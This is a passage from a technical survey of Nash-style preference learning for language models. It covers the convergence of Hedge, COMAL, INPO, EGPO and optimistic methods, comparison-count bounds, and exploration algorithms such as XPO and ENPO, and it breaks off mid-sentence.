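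COMAL's theorem also assumes that some von Neumann winner gives positive probability to every response that the starting policy can produce. A language model gives every text positive probability, so the assumption, taken literally, would require every text, even gibberish, to win half its comparisons against the winner. The inequality above holds without this assumption, so the distance still never grows.

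### A test on three responses

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues compared the methods on a small game in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. The game's only von Neumann winner puts probabilities (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) on A, B and C. Every method started from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

| Method | What the current policy did |
|---|---|
| Hedge with exact win rates | moved away from the winner |
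| Repeated DPO | jumped between policies that almost always give one answer |
| Repeated IPO (INPO's loss without the fixed reference) | cycled, like Hedge |
| SPPO | cycled, like Hedge |
| INPO | converged, but to a different point |
| COMAL | converged to the winner |

The winner here gives positive probability to all three responses, so by the proof above, Hedge cannot converge. DPO behaves worse because each round ends at a nearly deterministic policy. New comparisons then favour whichever response beats the policy's usual one, and the next round switches to it. SPPO's approximation of Z_t evidently makes little difference in a game this small.

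This was a favourable test because the game satisfies COMAL's support assumption exactly and each round had enough samples to make the win rates practically exact. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for up to 42 rounds. COMAL's best checkpoint beat INPO's best 51.3% of the time, which is nearly a tie.

### When the opponent stands still

MPO's practical version differs from its theory. To save memory, Wang and colleagues use one extra model as both the reference policy and the opponent, and replace it with the current policy at fixed intervals. The opponent is frozen between replacements, so the learner is no longer solving a game.

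Carrying out these updates exactly shows the consequence. Each inner step leads to a policy proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( c P(y beats π_ref) ),

where the number c grows from zero towards 1/β as the steps accumulate. This is an ordinary Hedge step of size c, however long the interval is. The sequence of reference policies would then spiral away from a full-support winner, exactly as Hedge does. COMAL avoids the problem by solving the inner game with INPO, whose opponent is always the current policy.

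In experiments on safety, Wang and colleagues found that a moving reference did better than a fixed one. But Hedge also has a moving reference, so the result is not evidence that the policy reached an equilibrium.

### Two anchors for a neural network

All these proofs treat the probability of each response as a separate number that an update can set. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) instead studies policies with shared parameters, trained by gradient steps on their own samples. It proves that the final policy converges under certain conditions on the network, but only if β is above a threshold that depends on how the parameters control the probabilities. The paper leaves open whether the threshold reflects a real instability or a weakness of the proof. In its simulations with a small β, the policy did not improve steadily, which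 suggests that at least some of the instability is real.

The proposed remedy, Nash Prox, keeps the original reference policy and adds a second KL penalty towards another anchor, a recent version of the model. The second penalty makes each inner game stable. Unlike in COMAL, the target is still the regularised Nash policy, because the original reference never moves. If the second penalty has strength β/s, the divergence from π* shrinks by a factor of 1 + s/2 each time the second anchor moves, apart from a residual error from solving the inner game approximately. In one experiment the second penalty was ten times as strong as the first, so s was 0.1 and a tenfold reduction would take about 47 moves of the anchor.

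In practice the anchor moves continuously, as a running average of the model's past weights. There is no theoretical justification for replacing the average policy with averaged weights, but here they only provide a slowly changing anchor. On prompts outside the training set, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model won 56% of the time against one trained with online IPO, which is the same method without the second anchor.

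### Looking one step ahead

The moving reference works because its update uses win rates against the next policy. These win rates are unknown until the inner game is solved, but the trial step of an extragradient method estimates them. Arkadi Nemirovski's 2004 mirror-prox algorithm uses the same approximation.

One step on the running example shows the effect. From the uniform policy with η = 1, the trial step is the same as Hedge's first step and gives (0.356, 0.322, 0.322). The second update starts again from the uniform policy but uses the win rates against the trial policy, which gives (0.356, 0.320, 0.324). This differs only slightly from the trial policy, but the divergence from w falls from 0.0872 to 0.0861, whereas Hedge's step raised it to 0.0883.

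EGPO combines this idea with the KL penalty. With K possible responses and a step size of at most 1/(β + 2K + 1), Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π* || π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π* || π_0).

They present a linear rate like this, where the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, as an advantage over mirror descent. But COMAL's analysis gives penalised mirror descent a linear rate too. The two differ in how the rate depends on β. These are the numbers of rounds that each theorem needs for a tenfold reduction when there are three responses:

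| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent with the penalty | about 230 | about 23,000 |
| EGPO | about 160 | about 1,600 |

EGPO measures win rates twice per round, so at β = 0.1 it has no real advantage. This fits the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, in which mirror descent did about as well as EGPO when the penalty was strong. At β = 0.01 EGPO is clearly better. But with K = 1,000 responses, its guarantee at β = 0.01 requires about 460,000 rounds, because the permitted step size shrinks as K grows. The guarantee for mirror descent does not change with K. EGPO's dependence on K may come from the proof, but the 460,000-round requirement means the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a language model.

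A weak penalty also brings the policy close to the original equilibrium. If the reference policy is uniform and β = ε/(4 log K), EGPO's final policy has a duality gap of at most ε, on the doubled scale, after a number of rounds that grows roughly like 1/ε. But a weak penalty also makes EGPO more sensitive to noise. If each estimated win rate has an error with variance σ², the bound on the divergence never falls below 4σ² log(3K)/β. For three responses and β = 0.1, each estimate would have to average about 220 duels to lower this limit to 0.1, and a weaker penalty would require more.

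EGPO also spares developers from having to minimise a new loss every round and hope they have come close enough. Zhou and colleagues show that a single gradient step on a suitable loss reproduces each half of the update. That loss requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible responses, almost all of which are nonsense. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely. Tiapkin and colleagues consider uniform sampling impractical for language, and in their simulations with neural networks, EGPO's extra step was not enough to stabilise training.

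### Optimism without a penalty

Optimistic mirror descent avoids the second measurement by reusing the previous round's win rates. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies this to language models. According to the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the method needs on the order of 1/ε rounds to reach a gap of ε, while ordinary Hedge needs 1/ε². For a gap of 0.01, that means hundreds of rounds instead of tens of thousands, ignoring constants. But the guarantee is for the average policy, so it doesn't show that the final policy is good.

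Chen and colleagues prove a result about the final policy for a closely related algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights. It keeps a base policy b_t and updates it twice:

π_t(y) ∝ b_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_{t−1})),

b_{t+1}(y) ∝ b_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_t)).

If some von Neumann winner gives every response positive probability, the base policy converges to such a winner without any penalty, at a linear rate after an initial period. When there are several winners, the starting point determines which one it reaches, and a uniform start leads to the most random one.

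The assumption is the same as COMAL's, and gibberish poses the same problem for it. The initial period can also be very long. The bound on its length grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the winner, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 64. Chen and colleagues believe this bound is far from tight, though it is a large improvement on an earlier one that grew exponentially. They also cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that this algorithm's final policy can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions per player. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' convergence rate depends on the game.

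In simulations with 10 responses, the algorithm's duality gap fell at a linear rate in every game, while the gap for the penalised methods stopped falling at a level set by β. The algorithm still did best with 100 responses and a neural network. Methods that minimise a new loss each round, including SPPO, failed to converge when they had only ten gradient steps per round. Chen and colleagues did not have the computing resources to test a language model.

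### When the learner sees single duels

The convergence rates so far assume that the win rates are known. When each round gives only one noisy result, the final policy once seemed unavoidably worse than the average. If a player sees only its own actions and payoffs, the gap of the average policy can shrink like t^(−1/2), but no algorithm can guarantee better than t^(−1/3) for the expected gap of the final policy, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at t^(−1/2), a million at t^(−1/3) and a hundred million at t^(−1/4).

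However, a learner that compares two responses sees both of them, and this extra information is enough for the final policy to converge quickly. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) presents an algorithm whose final policy converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability. In September, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improved the dependence on the number of actions to the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. So learning from duels can give both a fast rate and a usable final policy, at least in games small enough to write down as a table.

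### Other penalties

Nash-MD's mixture of current and reference policies works only with the usual penalty, KL(π || π_ref). In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) allow other penalties by adding a term of the developer's choice to SPPO's squared loss. They prove that, with exact updates, the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty if the step size is no larger than the penalty strength and the penalty is at least as strongly curved as the usual one.

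The forward divergence KL(π_ref || π), which penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives, fails the curvature condition as soon as the policy makes two responses more likely than the reference does. Adding it to the usual penalty meets the condition, because the sum is at least as curved as the usual penalty alone. This combination also gave the largest improvement with Mistral-7B, one of the models that Tang and colleagues trained. A stronger forward penalty made answers shorter, while the usual penalty raised the win rate.

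### Conversations and other long tasks

Averaging becomes more awkward when a task has several steps. Suppose half the policies from training propose plan X in their first reply and carry it out in the second, and the other half do the same with plan Y. To follow the average policy, a developer must choose one policy at the start and keep it for the whole conversation. If the developer chose again for each reply, the second reply would carry out a different plan from the one proposed half the time.

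Good final policies are also harder to obtain. Wang and colleagues found that standard deep reinforcement learning methods ended far from equilibrium even in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. Lior Shani and colleagues developed MTPO, which applies mirror descent with the KL penalty to multi-turn tasks such as conversations with a language model. Munos and colleagues report that MTPO's final policy provably converges to the regularised Nash policy, but the speed depends on one divided by the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. That factor is a million if the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, and a language model's rarest responses are far less likely than that.

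## How many comparisons does learning need?

Most of the convergence theorems for the final policy assume that the learner knows every win rate. The learner can then approach the equilibrium through more rounds of self-play, which take computing time but no new labels. If the win rates are only estimates, more rounds on the same data bring the policy closer to the equilibrium of the estimated game, which may differ from that of the real game.

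Computing the equilibrium of an estimated game is fairly quick. With a KL penalty, *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that the two players' combined divergence from the estimated equilibrium is at most 16/(β²(t+1)) after t rounds, twice Nash-MD's bound for a single player. Without a penalty, optimistic Hedge brings the average policies within order log K / T of an equilibrium after T rounds when each player has K options. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee better than log₂ K / (24T), on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, once T is at least log₂ K. With 1,000 options, this limit is only 0.004 after 100 rounds.

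Estimating the win rates takes many more comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 comparisons of the same pair are enough to find its win rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Finding it to within 1 point takes about 18,400, because reducing the error to a fifth requires 25 times as many comparisons.

### Duelling bandits

Most duelling-bandit algorithms explore first and then commit, according to the survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues. They hold duels until one option is very probably the best, then duel it with itself for the remaining rounds. Suppose the better of two options wins 60% of their duels, and the learner will play a million rounds. About 690 duels reduce the chance of choosing the wrong option to one in a million. Each duel adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 69. Choosing wrongly would add 0.2 in every remaining round, but because this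 is so unlikely, it raises the expected total by only about 0.2.

If the better option wins with probability ½ + Δ, the same calculation gives a regret of about log T / (2Δ). For K options, Yue and colleagues prove an expected regret of order (K/Δ) log T, where Δ is the best option's smallest margin, and show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They assume more than a Condorcet winner. The options must have a single order, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A's margin over C must be at least as large as both A's margin over B and B's margin over C, and no larger than their sum.

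These bounds depend heavily on Δ. With Δ = 0.001, the calculation for two options gives 6.9 million duels, more than the learner has. The worst case is a margin of about 1/√T, where T duels are barely enough to tell the options apart and the regret is of order √T. Logarithmic regret is therefore possible for any fixed margin, but a bound that covers all margins must grow at least as fast as √T.

When no Condorcet winner exists, identifying a single option is not enough. Sparring Exp4.P, the algorithm of Dudík and colleagues, needs no margin. Its regret bound implies that on the order of K log(|Π|/δ)/ε² comparisons are enough for a gap of ε.

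### Comparing sequences of actions

A learner that controls a robot may have to learn both what people prefer and how its surroundings respond. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that preferences add little difficulty if they come from a hidden reward. Its method places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and the people who give feedback. The interface stores all the reward functions consistent with their answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions), the interface checks whether those functions nearly agree on it. If so, it returns a reward without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the trajectory several times with a fixed one, and the interface converts the win rate into a reward.

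The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with ordinary rewards. The number of comparisons is of order d²/(α²g²), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how many episodes it runs. Here d is the eluder dimension of the set of candidate reward functions, α is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible differences in reward, and g is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate.

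The eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of cases that each surprise the learner. A case is surprising if two candidate functions nearly agree on all the earlier cases but clearly disagree on this one. If the reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, the dimension is 20 up to logarithmic factors, because each surprise provides information about a new combination of weights. With three responses and no assumption about how their win rates are related, the dimension is three, one for each pair.

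The bound can be enormous when the slope α is small. If one trajectory's total reward is 10 units higher than another's, it loses only about one comparison in 22,000, so it is hard to estimate the size of its lead from its win rate. The slope at that point is 0.000045, and 1/α² is about 500 million. Wang and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis could avoid this exponential growth.

Sometimes no number of comparisons is enough to identify the action with the higher average reward. Suppose people always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. One action always leads to outcome 2, while another leads to outcomes 1 and 3 with equal probability. The comparisons reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between their rewards, so either action could have the higher average. The preference game avoids this problem because it scores actions by how often they beat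 each other, and these two tie because each wins half the time.

Wang and colleagues find a von Neumann winner under general preferences by giving each player a separate copy of the environment. If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, two no-regret learners can play against each other. With S states, A actions and H steps, on the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons are enough for a duality gap of ε on the doubled scale.

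When people judge whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood. The learner keeps every model of the environment and of people's preferences that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. It then makes a plan as if the most favourable of these models were true, and tries it. If the plan works less well than predicted, the new data count against that model. The number of comparisons again grows like 1/ε², multiplied by the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the number of candidate models. But the learner has to search over all plausible models and policies at once, which is impractical for large networks.

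### Why a KL penalty makes learning faster

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for the game with a KL penalty that also needs order 1/ε² comparisons, which implies a best-response regret of order √T. Later work reduced the regret to order log T, which is possible because the penalty greatly reduces the effect of small errors in the win rates.

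Suppose every estimated win rate is within e of the true one. Let π̂ be the regularised Nash policy of the estimated game, and let π̃ be the opponent that does best against it in the real game. In the estimated game, π̂ scores at least ½ against every opponent, including π̃. The penalties are the same in both games, so the gap can come only from errors in the win rates:

gap(π̂) ≤ P̂(π̂ beats π̃) − P(π̂ beats π̃) ≤ e,

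where P̂ is the estimated probability. Without a penalty, the argument ends here, and halving the error halves the bound on the gap.

The next step uses the symmetry of the game. If π̃ were the same as π̂, the errors would cancel, because every policy ties with itself in both games. They matter only to the extent that the two policies differ. Writing D for Σ|π̃(y) − π̂(y)|, this means that

gap(π̂) ≤ eD.

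The penalty, in turn, limits how different the policies can be. Because the KL penalty is curved, an opponent whose best reply is far from π̂ must gain a lot by moving there instead of copying π̂. More precisely, the gap is at least βD²/2, so D is at most √(2 gap(π̂)/β). Substituting this into the previous inequality gives

gap(π̂) ≤ 2e²/β.

With β = 0.1 and errors of 1 percentage point, the bound on the gap falls from 0.01 to 0.002.

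This is a simplified version of a proof by Lee and colleagues. After t comparisons, the error is typically of order 1/√t, so the gap is of order 1/√t without a penalty and 1/t with one. Over T rounds, the sum of 1/√t grows like 2√T and the sum of 1/t grows like log T. For a million rounds, the sums are about 2,000 and 14.

In the running example, suppose the learner compares each of the three pairs equally often and wants 95% confidence. These are the total numbers of comparisons that the two inequalities require:

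| Target gap | No penalty | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 72,000 | about 14,000 |
| 0.001 | about 7.2 million | about 144,000 |

The two columns have different targets, because the penalty also moves the equilibrium.

The squared bound is better only if e is less than β/2. With β ≈ 0.0017, as in INPO's experiments, e would have to be below 0.085 percentage points. Reaching that accuracy would take about 2.5 million comparisons for a single pair, so the faster rate probably contributed little to the success of those experiments.

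### Greedy sampling

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a logarithmic regret bound for learners that see rewards directly. Their algorithm adds a bonus to responses whose rewards are uncertain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, extended the result to general preferences and showed that the bonus is unnecessary. By contrast, Nan and colleagues' method, BENPO, explores deliberately.

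In each round of greedy sampling, the learner draws one response from its current policy and another from the reference policy, and obtains a single comparison. It then refits a preference model to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. The next policy is the regularised Nash policy of the fitted model, with no allowance for uncertainty. If one of N candidate models is exactly right, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

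best-response regret ≤ constant × exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is a version of the eluder dimension.

The logarithm of N appears because maximum likelihood has to rule out the wrong models. Wu and colleagues prove that the fitted model's squared errors over all the recorded pairs sum to at most log(N/δ). With 2^100 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the root-mean-square error after 10,000 comparisons is at most 8.5 percentage points. But this is an average over past pairs, and the fitted model may be much less accurate on the next one. The eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

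The exponential factor concerns coverage, or how well the data represent the responses that matter for the final policy. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the regularised Nash policy can make a response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. Any response that matters will therefore eventually appear in samples from the reference policy. The factor is about 2.7 for β = 1, 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 10^255 for β = 0.0017.

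The factor in the proof is larger than this headline suggests, because it grows like exp(9/β). Even for β = 1, it multiplies d · log(NT/δ) by about 130,000. The gap in a single round cannot exceed 1, so total regret over T rounds is at most T even without the theorem. With β = 1, N = 2, d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound falls below T only after about 2.4 million rounds.

Greedy sampling worked far better in simulations with six responses and randomly chosen preferences. Over five runs, its regret grew about as slowly as that of methods that favour uncertain responses, though it ended slightly higher. Wu and colleagues tested only values of β between ⅓ and 1, for which the penalty is strong. They also found the Nash policy by applying its fixed-point formula repeatedly, which is easy with six responses but would take a lot of computation if repeated every round for a language model.

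Wu and colleagues also prove that learning from a fixed dataset needs only order 1/ε comparisons. The bound is proportional to a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a pair's frequency under the reference policy to its frequency in the dataset. If some pair is 100 times rarer in the dataset than under the reference policy, the bound is 100 times larger.

### Other penalties

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor and allow any penalty that is curved enough in the sense used above, such as one based on the chi-squared divergence. In exchange, they make stronger assumptions about preferences and data. Each response has a vector φ(y) of d known features, and

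P(y beats y') = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y') ),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. This generalised bilinear preference model can represent cycles, including the running example. It also includes Bradley–Terry with a linear reward, provided that one of the features is constant.

The coverage assumption is that the learner has a separate sampling policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. A number C measures the variation in the direction where it is smallest. Because the feature vectors have length at most 1, 1/C is at least d. Each round compares a response from the greedy policy with one from the sampling policy. Ignoring constants, the best-response regret is at most the smaller of

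d⁴ (log T)² / (βC) and d² √(T/C) · log T.

As the penalty weakens, the first bound becomes useless and only the second remains useful. Lee and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues' result has no second bound to fall back on. They also say that its bound grows like (log T)² for bilinear preferences, because d in its formula then also grows with log T.

The powers of d are a serious limitation. With ten features, β = 0.1 and the best possible C, both bounds exceed a million after a million rounds, so they guarantee nothing yet. For this situation, Lee and colleagues offer a second algorithm, which explores for a fixed period and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C², where Θ has rank 2r. This bound grows faster with T than the first two, but more slowly with the number of features.

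### When only the top-ranked response counts

Kang proves a constant bound for greedy learning, but it applies only to temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by choosing the top-ranked response. This bound is compatible with the logarithmic ones because they use a different measure, and the same errors affect the two measures differently.

In the earlier two-answer example with β = 1, the ideal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, which is also how often that answer wins a comparison. After n comparisons, the fitted policy gives each answer with probability equal to its share of wins so far. That share keeps varying around the true value, and the average shortfall in the penalised objective is about 1/(2n). Over T rounds, the shortfalls add up to about ½ log T.

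The top-ranked answer is wrong only if the better answer has lost at least half its comparisons. The probability of this is below one in 40,000 after 100 comparisons and below one in a billion after 200. Because these probabilities shrink exponentially, their sum stays finite however many rounds follow. The learner soon ranks the better answer first, but it keeps adjusting how often to give it.

Kang's general proof works the same way. If the best response leads the second best by a fixed margin, a fitted reward that ranks them wrongly must differ from the true reward by at least a fixed amount. The probability of an error that large falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. When learning from a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for an expected regret of ε therefore grows only as log(1/ε).

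The theorem's margin assumption is strict because it applies to every reward function the learner might fit. Suppose these functions are weighted sums of features and the weights can take any value in a range. If two of the functions had different best responses, gradually changing the weights from one to the other would produce a tie at some point, which the assumption forbids. All the functions would therefore have to agree on the best response before any comparisons were collected, so there would be nothing to learn.

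A margin for the true reward alone may be enough. In Kang's simulation, total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds even though the fitted class violates the margin assumption by including a reward function that ties all six responses. But even a margin for the true reward can be rare. Kang required a lead of at least 0.2 on each of 20,000 prompts, and the first 46 randomly generated problems failed.

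### The bounds side by side

The table omits constant factors. In each row, N is the number of candidate models and d is the measure of complexity used there.

| Setting | Kind of regret | Bound | Main constants | What the learner must compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duelling bandit with ordered options (Yue and colleagues) | Shortfall against the best option | (K/Δ) log T | Smallest margin Δ | Win counts |
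| Duelling bandit with any preferences (Dudík and colleagues) | External regret | √(KT log(\|Π\|/δ)) | Number of policies | A weight for every policy |
| Trajectories with a hidden reward (Wang and colleagues) | Reward lost against the best policy | (H/α) √(dT log(NT/δ)), plus a term for learning the environment | Slope α, number of steps H | The best plan over all plausible models |
| Trajectories with general preferences (Wang and colleagues) | Duality gap of the final output | √(d log(NT/δ)/T), plus a term for learning the environment | Complexity of preferences and environment | An equilibrium over all plausible models |
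| KL penalty, general preferences (Ye and colleagues) | Best-response regret | √T | Complexity of the preference models | An equilibrium and an opponent chosen for uncertainty |
| KL penalty, general preferences (Wu and colleagues) | Best-response regret | exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ) | exp(9/β) in the full proof | A fitted model and its Nash policy |
| Any curved penalty, bilinear preferences (Lee and colleagues) | Best-response regret | The smaller of d⁴(log T)²/(βC) and d²√(T/C) · log T | Coverage C | A fitted model and its Nash policy |
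| KL penalty, Bradley–Terry (Kang) | Reward lost by the top-ranked response | Constant | Margin for every candidate reward | An exact fit and its top-ranked response |

Some of these rates cannot be improved. Without a penalty or a fixed margin, near-ties make regret of order √T unavoidable. With a KL penalty, logarithmic growth is natural. In the example of the two answers, no method can estimate an unknown win rate much more accurately than by counting wins, so the shortfalls must add up to order log T for at least some win rates.

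Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the exponential dependence on 1/β is also necessary. The bound of 2e²/β has no exponential factor, but it assumes that every estimated win rate is accurate. The exponential factor appears when the learner relies on the reference policy to supply comparisons, because that policy may almost never produce some of the responses the best policy uses.

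## Must the learner seek out unfamiliar responses?

A learner that samples from its own policy gets no feedback on responses it almost never produces, even if they are the best ones. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer with probability ε and a bad one otherwise, and the good answer's reward is one unit higher. The best penalised policy multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0067, it gives the good answer 99% of the time. With β = 0.01, it would still give the good answer that often if ε were 10^−41, but a learner sampling from the reference policy would almost certainly never see it.

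In a game, the learner also needs data on opponents. To determine whether another policy beats its own, it needs comparisons that include the other policy's responses, which its own policy may never produce.

### Optimism when there is a hidden reward

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "passive exploration" for methods that rely on the randomness of the current policy. Its example is online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy and refits that policy to all the comparisons so far. For any β below about 0.087, the paper constructs a problem with two responses on which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best penalised score. That is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

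Their own method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference policy, then chooses the next policy to minimise

α Σ log π(ỹ_i) + Σ (DPO loss on comparison i),

where α sets the strength of the new term. The term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy has already supplied.

Suppose answer A is common, answer B is rare, and every comparison so far has been between A and itself. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so it doesn't move online DPO away from the reference policy. XPO's extra term favours whichever available policy gives A least often, so the next policy gives B more often. If B wins its comparisons with A, the learner has found a better answer, and if it loses, the DPO loss pushes the policy back towards A.

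This is a form of optimism, which means acting as if the most favourable view consistent with the data were true. In DPO's formula for the reward, r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, the last term is the highest penalised score that any policy can reach. If r(ỹ) is held fixed, a lower π(ỹ) makes this term larger. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours one that implies a higher attainable score.

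Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall shrinks like √(C/T), apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the range of rewards. C, the coverability of the policy class, measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover all the policies in the class, regardless of how well the reference policy covers them. In the two-answer example, C is at most 2, because choosing A or B with equal probability makes each answer at least half as likely as any policy does. The reference policy's coverage is far worse, since it gives B with probability ε.

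If rewards span R units, the factor for the range of rewards grows like exp(2R), which is about 500 million for R = 10. Xie and colleagues call this exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove it by basing the bonus on preference probabilities instead of rewards.

XPO's empirical support is thin. After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with XPO and 27.3% with the same procedure without the extra term. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, the scores were 27.2% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can change such results by 3 or 4 points, so the gains could be noise.

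A bonus can also fail to encourage exploration. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that a common kind of bonus, added while fitting the reward, fails in this way when training also has a KL penalty. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that earlier bonuses rely on averages over the current policy's responses, which are hard to estimate from limited comparisons. A few early losses can then make the policy abandon a promising kind of answer.

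Their method, DEPO, keeps track of what the comparisons have covered. It describes each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the two responses' features, which come from the language model's internal activations. The bonus for a pair is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + Σ ψ_s ψ_sᵀ, summed over past comparisons.

With λ = 1 and ψ of length 1, the square root is 1 for a direction that no comparison has covered and 0.1 after 99 comparisons in it. DEPO outperformed the methods it was tested against, but its practical version computes the bonus only for recorded responses, so it cannot directly favor an answer that the model has never produced. The theory measures a task's difficulty by how much the sampled pairs vary in every direction of the feature space. In the two-answer example, this variation is at most about 2ε at the start, so a very rare good answer still makes the task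 extremely hard by this measure.

### A game in which INPO never leaves the start

XPO's argument relies on a hidden reward and a single score to maximise, but a preference game may have neither. Nan and colleagues first show that the same problem also arises in preference games, using an example with three responses. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C tie. The reference policy assigns probability ε = exp(−1/(4β)) to each of A and C, and the rest to B.

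INPO draws both responses from its current policy. As long as every pair consists of B and B, its loss is the same for all policies, so the reference policy remains a valid choice. A batch of n pairs contains 2n responses, each of which is A or C with probability 2ε, so the chance that the batch contains anything but B is at most 4nε. Adding up the rounds from 0 to T shows that if

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β)),

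then with probability at least 1 − δ INPO has seen only B and can still be at the reference policy.

For β = 0.01, the exponential is about 7 × 10^10. With δ = 0.05, INPO could collect 900 million pairs and still have a 95% chance of learning nothing.

Nan and colleagues describe the resulting duality gap as a constant, but the lower bound in their proof, β KL(π_ref || π*) on the scale used here, depends on β and is only about 0.04 for β = 0.01. A direct calculation gives a stronger bound. An opponent that always answers A wins almost every comparison with the reference policy and incurs a penalty of β log(1/ε), which is exactly ¼. Its score is therefore about ¾ for every β, so the gap is at least about ¼.

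### A separate policy for finding gaps in the data

Nan and colleagues' solution, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy, the explorer, solely to choose informative comparisons. Each round has three steps.

The learner first collects pairs of responses, one from an earlier version of its policy and one from the explorer, and adds them to a permanent store. It then compares each stored response with fresh samples from the current policy to estimate how often the response beats that policy.

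Next, the learner updates its policy by fitting the Hedge-like target to these win rates, as in INPO. ENPO adds a term that rewards the learner for giving its own recent responses a high probability. This keeps the new policy close to the last one, so that the explorer's unusual data does not destabilise training. XPO's extra term instead lowers the probability of familiar responses.

Finally, the learner chooses a new explorer. For any alternative policy π, let D(y) = log(π_t(y)/π(y)) be its disagreement with the current policy on response y. ENPO searches for the explorer and the alternative that maximise

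[ average D over the learner's samples − average D over the explorer's samples ]² / ( λ + Σ [D(y) − D(y')]² ),

where the sum covers the stored pairs, averaged within each round. The ratio is large when the alternative agrees with the current policy on the stored pairs but disagrees with it on the explorer's responses. In the three-response game, if every stored pair is B and B, the sum in the denominator is zero for every alternative. The numerator then favours an explorer that produces A or C, which the current policy almost never does.

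ENPO's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and its bound depends on a power of 1/β instead of an exponential. This is an improvement as β approaches zero, but the constants are very large. With β = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the range of probabilities in the three-response game, the theorem guarantees a gap below ¼ only after about 10^18 rounds, even if its measure of coverage is as small as possible. At the same β, the lower bound for INPO rules out success only below about 900 million pairs.

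The theorem also requires the number of comparisons to grow each round. By round t the store holds t(t + 1) responses, and ENPO compares each with t fresh samples, for a total of about t³ comparisons. Round 100 takes about a million, and the first 100 rounds take 26 million. Since the gap shrinks like 1/√T and the total number of comparisons grows like T⁴, halving the gap takes about 256 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many needed at the usual square-root rate. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimise the batch size and expect that better sampling could reduce it.

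### Logarithmic regret at a computational price

The second algorithm, BENPO, needs only one comparison per round. It fits a preference model to the comparisons so far, computes that model's regularised Nash policy and draws a response y from that policy. It then searches all possible responses for the y' whose chance of beating y is most uncertain, meaning that it varies most across the preference models consistent with the data. People or an AI judge compare y with y', and BENPO includes the result in the next fit.

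The earlier bound of 2e²/β on the gap assumed accurate win rates for every pair, but Nan and colleagues show that accuracy is needed only between responses the current policy gives and their most uncertain opponents. BENPO asks about exactly those pairs, so it doesn't rely on the reference policy to produce them. The resulting best-response regret is of order

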